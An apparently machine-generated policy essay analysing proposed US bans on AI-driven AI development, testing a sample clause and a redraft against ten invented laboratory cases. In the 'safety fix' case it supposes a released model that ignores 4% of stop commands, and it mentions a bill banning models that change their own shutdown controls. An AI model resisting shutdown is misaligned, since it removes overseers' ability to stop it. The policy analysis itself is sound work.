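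A safe harbor protects anyone who follows certain steps. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A moratorium should not copy these conditions, because a laboratory could publish both documents and still let agents build its next model. A better safe harbor would protect a developer that kept complete logs, tested the filter before using it, and reported an unexpected gain within, say, 14 days. The developer would lose this protection if it described the work falsely, so it would have a reason to label projects accurately.

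### Expiry dates

Sanders's data-center moratorium would end when Congress passes further laws. Hawley's evaluation program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisTrack. A fixed end date is fairer to companies, but it makes it easier to plan a stockpile of improvements for the day the ban lapses, especially if a laboratory can label its search for them as testing or documentation. Ending the ban on a condition makes this planning harder, but may leave the ban in force long after it is needed.

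One solution is to let the ban expire after two years unless Congress renews it, but keep the logging and reporting duties for several years longer. Inspectors could then trace a sudden improvement back to work done during the ban. Under a general federal statute, people who break a temporary law remain liable after it expires, unless that law provides otherwise. A drafter should not include such an exception, because companies would then have little to fear from breaking the ban in its final months.

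### Large companies and foreign laboratories

Broad duties tend to favor large companies. Suppose compliance takes ten people and costs $3 million a year. That is 0.1% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $3 billion, but 15% of a start-up's budget of $20 million. Khanna's plan would add extensive liability insurance, which a start-up might not be able to buy. Exempting small developers from most duties would remove much of this disadvantage, and published rulings would save them legal fees. Large companies would still have an advantage in negotiating licenses, which is a reason to use fixed rules where possible and to set deadlines for the regulator's decisions.

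The other objection is that restricted work will move abroad. A commenter in *rtfb on the new proposed caip ai bill*, a LessWrong discussion of an earlier proposal, compares such laws to domestic limits on gain-of-function research, which scientists can carry out "in Norway and Wuhan instead". Moving a frontier laboratory is harder because it needs huge numbers of chips and reliable power. The data-center bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable rules, according to LegisLetter. Export controls and rules on foreign affiliates could together stop American companies from moving their agents overseas.

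They would do much less about independent foreign laboratories that already have chips, or about researchers who leave to join them. The threat of prison could encourage more researchers to go, especially if they cannot tell which experiments are lawful. Logging duties and civil fines would give them less reason to leave, so a country acting alone could start with those and reserve prison for people who falsify records or knowingly defy an order to stop.

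## A sample definition applied to ten cases

The gaps in these definitions are easier to judge together, by applying one clause to one set of facts. The clause below is an illustration and isn't taken from any bill, though its wording resembles the draft in the Forbes column.

> No person may use an AI system to materially advance a more capable AI system. This section does not apply to routine support, including testing and documentation.

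Suppose an American laboratory is about to use $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train a successor to its flagship model. In each of the ten cases, the flagship or an agent running on it does part of the work. The numbers are invented except for the kernel's savings, which match those of AlphaEvolve's kernel.

Counting the definition's errors requires a standard for which cases should need permission. Under the standard used here, the laboratory should need permission to use an AI-made gain in its own development work if the gain saves at least 5% of training cost or removes at least a tenth of a system's failures. Smaller gains and repairs to released models should not need permission. This is only one of several standards that a legislature might choose. By this standard, six of the ten cases should need permission, and the other four (code completion, the kernel, the tuning runs and the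 safety fix) should not.

A sponsor and an opponent of the ban would judge the results differently. The sponsor here shares Casar's aim of halting AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", as the Orlando Advocate quotes him. The opponent agrees with Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. In a statement published by ITIF (2026), Castro called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that could mean losing medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and savings for families. This opponent would prefer no ban but, if one passed, would want it to be narrow and predictable and not to favor foreign companies.

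### How the sample clause handles them

**Code completion.** An engineer saves 25 minutes by accepting 40 suggestions from a code-completion tool while she edits the program that feeds data to the successor. The clause allows this, as both sides would want, because the work is routine in every sense of the word.

**The kernel.** An agent writes a kernel that shortens a 90-day training run by 1%, or about 22 hours. The definition sets no number for "materially", so a prosecutor could point out that every later run keeps the gain, and the laboratory could reply that 22 hours is trivial. The opponent's engineers could not plan around this uncertainty, and the sponsor's prosecutors might spend years on a very small gain.

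**Practice problems.** The flagship writes a million mathematics problems with worked solutions. The successor trains on them and reaches the flagship's score with 12% less compute than it would have needed otherwise. Few judges would call 12% immaterial, so the clause restricts this work. The sponsor would approve of this result, but the opponent would not.

**The grader.** The flagship grades two million of the successor's attempts at programming tasks, and an engineer uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The successor's failure rate falls from 40% to 30%. Grading is a form of testing, so the flagship's grading is exempt, even though the successor learns from the grades. The sponsor would see this as a large gap in the law.

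**Tuning runs.** An agent makes 300 short training runs on a small model and finds settings that save 8% of its compute. Three months later, engineers use the settings in the successor. They save only 2% there, because settings that suit a small model often suit a large one less well. The clause probably allows this, since the small model was less capable than the flagship and nobody had started training the successor when the agent did its work. That is the right result by the 5% standard, but only by luck, because the clause would also have allowed the work if the full 8% had carried over. The sponsor would still object to an agent choosing the settings.

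**The thirty-second approval.** An agent writes a plan for testing 60 mixtures of training data, and a researcher approves it in thirty seconds. Engineers then run the experiments. The best mixture saves 7% and resembles one of 12 that the researcher had sketched herself a week earlier. The clause applies to a person who uses an AI system, so her approval is no defence, whether or not it was nominal. But the laboratory could argue that the plan is documentation, and a court might agree or might limit that word to records of past work. Under the monitoring bill that the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes, a laboratory that counted a thirty-second approval as a review might at least have to explain that choice.

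**The safety fix.** The released flagship ignores 4% of commands to stop. An agent retrains it, and the rate falls to 0.5%. Because the model now follows instructions more closely, its failure rate on programming tasks also falls, from 50% to 44%. The repaired model counts as "a more capable AI system", and the exemption covers testing but not repair, so the clause restricts the fix even though both sides would want it allowed.

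**The run report.** An agent finishes a training run and writes a 900-word report that recommends larger batches of data. The next agent reads it and changes one line in the successor's settings file, which saves 6%. The clause probably allows both steps, because the report is documentation and the laboratory can call a one-line change routine. The opponent would be satisfied with this result, but the sponsor would object that one agent is directing another.

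**The contractor.** A Singapore company working for the laboratory trains a small model on five million of the flagship's answers. The small model fails 35% of programming tasks, while a similar one trained without those answers fails 50%. The laboratory then uses the contractor's model to run ten times as many research agents for the same money. Since the clause does not mention work abroad, courts would presume that "no person" refers to conduct in the United States. Even if the training took place there, the laboratory could argue that the small model is less capable than the flagship. The sponsor would want this work restricted, and the opponent would dislike a rule that sends it overseas. In their summary, Sanders and Casar also promise penalties for attempts to "circumvent" their pause. Similar wording would probably help only if the arrangement was new.

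**The scaffold.** An agent rewrites the scaffold, the software around the flagship model, without changing the model's weights. This raises the success rate of the laboratory's research agents from 30% to 48% at $5 a task. Whether the sample definition covers the change depends on whether "system" includes the scaffold. A draft statute by Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, treats someone who "substantially modifies the weights" of an existing model as the developer of the modified model. If a court read the sample clause similarly, the laboratory would not have developed a new system, because the weights did not change.

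| Case | Verdict | Deciding word | Sponsor satisfied? | Opponent satisfied? | By the 5% standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Allowed | "routine" | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Kernel | Unclear | "materially" | No | No | Undecided |
| Practice problems | Restricted | "materially" | Yes | No | Right |
| Grader | Allowed | "testing" | No | Yes | Wrongly allowed |
| Tuning runs | Allowed | "more capable" | No | Yes | Right, by luck |
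| Thirty-second approval | Unclear | "documentation" | No | No | Undecided |
| Safety fix | Restricted | "more capable" | No | No | Wrongly restricted |
| Run report | Allowed | "documentation" | No | Yes | Wrongly allowed |
| Contractor | Allowed | "person" | No | No | Wrongly allowed |
| Scaffold | Unclear | "system" | No | No | Undecided |

The clause gets three of the ten cases right, wrongly allows three, wrongly restricts one and leaves three undecided. Code completion is the only case in which both sides get what they want, and in half the cases neither does. The phrase "more capable" does harm in two ways. It helps the laboratory defend the tuning runs and the contractor's small model, and it brings a safety repair under the ban.

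### The same cases under the pending proposals

The Sanders–Casar bill now before Congress would not sort these cases any better. Reason points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The bill bans systems that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and this ban does not depend on how the laboratory uses the flagship on a given day. If the flagship counts as such a system, possessing it is illegal, which makes all ten cases illegal, including the four that should be unrestricted. If it does not, this part of the bill restricts none of the cases and wrongly allows six.

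Khanna's ban on recursively self-improving models would probably also allow all ten, because a person took part in each. The summary that Stan describes also bans models that change their own shutdown controls. That ban could cover the safety fix, in which an agent running on the flagship retrained the flagship to obey commands to stop. The researcher who ordered the fix would have to show that the model had not acted on its own.

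Under Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days, the flagship's age would determine whether a use was allowed. Thirty days after the flagship was finished, the engineer could not use it to complete code in the successor's training program. On day 91, agents could do all the work described here. The rule would delay AI-assisted development without distinguishing large contributions from small ones. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams. Casar responded to his proposals by again calling for a ban.

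### A redraft

This longer clause, also only an illustration, includes a fix for each gap. The "starting date" is the day from which the law counts gains made by AI.

> 1. A covered developer needs a license to use an AI-made contribution in a successor system if, in the regulator's standard comparison, the contribution cuts the operations or chip time needed to reach a fixed score by at least 5%, or cuts the system's failures by at least 10% at the same cost per task. It also needs a license for any further contribution that would bring the total saving from AI-made contributions since the starting date above 20%.
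>
> 2. A contribution is AI-made if an AI system generated, designed or chose it, no matter who approved it, unless the developer shows that its staff would have had it by the same date without AI.
>
> 3. A successor system is any new or upgraded AI system, including its weights, scaffold and tools.
>
> 4. A covered developer is anyone who has trained a system with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Work that it controls, directs or pays for in any country counts as its own.
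>
> 5. AI systems may test any system, write any record, and repair systems that the developer released before the starting date. Without a license, the developer may not train a successor on the questions, answers or scores from tests, let agents that design or train a successor read the records, or build a successor using a system that such a repair made more capable.
>
> 6. Tasks on the regulator's list, such as code completion and restoring crashed jobs, need no comparison unless the developer has reason to expect a gain above the limits in paragraph 1. Agents doing these tasks may read the records they need.

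The limit has to mention chip time because the kernel does the same arithmetic as before, only faster. Counting operations alone would show no saving from any kernel.

| Case | New verdict | Reason | By the 5% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Allowed | Listed task | Right |
| Kernel | Allowed, but counts towards the total | Saves 1% | Right |
| Practice problems | License needed | Save 12% | Right |
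| Grader | License needed | Scores train a successor | Right |
| Tuning runs | License needed | Save 8% in the standard comparison | Wrongly restricted |
| Thirty-second approval | Unclear | Staff might have found the mixture themselves | Undecided |
| Safety fix | Allowed | Repairs a released system | Right |
| Run report | License needed | An agent training a successor reads it | Right |
| Contractor | License needed | The laboratory pays for the work | Right |
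| Scaffold | License needed | Removes about a quarter of failures | Right |

The redraft gets eight of the ten cases right, wrongly restricts one, wrongly allows none and leaves one undecided. The sponsor would now be satisfied with nine results, up from two, but the opponent would be satisfied with only three, down from four. The opponent has reason to complain, because six cases now need permission, up from two.

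### The errors that remain

Misclassifying the tuning runs is a new error that the short clause happened to avoid. The standard comparison uses a small model, on which the settings save 8%, and the regulator cannot know that they will save only 2% in the successor. The laboratory could ask for a larger comparison, but two runs of $10^{24}$ operations would take about 1.4 million chip-hours and cost $2.8 million at $2 an hour. The successor's whole training run would cost about $69 million at that price, so a 2% saving is worth only $1.4 million. A sensible laboratory would give up the settings or apply for a license.

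The law could use the purpose of the work instead of a measurement, as Ball does when he defines frontier research and development by what an activity is "intended" to do. Any tuning run meant to help a successor would then need permission from the start. But this would restrict all 300 runs, including those that found nothing, and a laboratory could say it was only studying small models.

The thirty-second approval stays undecided because of the exception for gains that staff would have had anyway. If the researcher would not have tried the winning mixture for months, the license should apply, but the laboratory could plausibly argue from her 12 sketches that she would have tried it that week. Her own estimate would not settle this, because people who rely heavily on AI may not know what they would have done without it. Removing the exception would decide the case, but it would also penalise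 a laboratory whenever an agent suggested something its staff already had on a list.

The redraft wrongly allows none of the ten cases, but this is weak evidence in its favor because it was written with those cases in mind. One can easily change the facts so that the clause allows more. Four AI-made gains of 4.9% each would together save about 18% without a license, although a fifth would raise the total to 22% and require one. If the Singapore company had no contract with the laboratory and published its training method, the laboratory could argue that the method was not AI-made because people had written it. Even with the facts unchanged, the verdict in the contractor case depends on records in Singapore that an American inspector might not be able to obtain.

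### The burden on ordinary work

The cost of the comparisons would be the easiest to estimate. Training a small model once with the old recipe and once with the new one, at about $10^{22}$ operations each, would take roughly 14,000 chip-hours and cost $28,000 together. A laboratory that tested 400 changes a year would spend about $11 million, or 0.4% of a $3 billion budget. A covered developer that tested 100 changes on a budget of $100 million would spend nearly 3%. Both would run many of these comparisons anyway to find out whether a change works, so the extra cost would be lower.

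Waiting for licenses could burden a laboratory more than running the comparisons. If the regulator took 30 days to decide on each license and a team needed five, one after another, the project would lose five months. The laboratory could shorten the delay by applying for several at once, but it often cannot know what to try next until it has used the previous change. The opponent sees the delay as the main harm because it postpones any medical or scientific work the successor would have done, while the sponsor would regard much of the delay as the purpose of the law.

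Some of the burden would fall on people who are not trying to build a more capable model. A covered developer's customer-service team would need a license to train a small chatbot on an AI grader's scores, because paragraph 5 applies however small the gain. The regulator could add an exception for narrow products, but would then have to check that nobody used them in research. Engineers would also have to keep two sets of file permissions, because an agent restoring a crashed job could read last night's report but an agent choosing the next run's settings could not. An agent that fixed the crash and then suggested better settings would move from permitted to restricted work within a single session. Laboratories would probably split such jobs between agents, which would make routine repairs slower and more awkward.

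Companies that have never trained a large model would escape most of this unless they worked for one that had. But the law would cover more of them as algorithms improve and the regulator lowers the compute threshold. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) suggests one way to limit this expansion. Its factors for deciding which companies to cover include whether compliance would "unduly burden" a small business and the company's potential to advance AI capabilities that matter for national security. A regulator that weighed both could exempt a university laboratory that had just crossed the threshold and still cover a small company whose agents were producing training recipes for a frontier developer.
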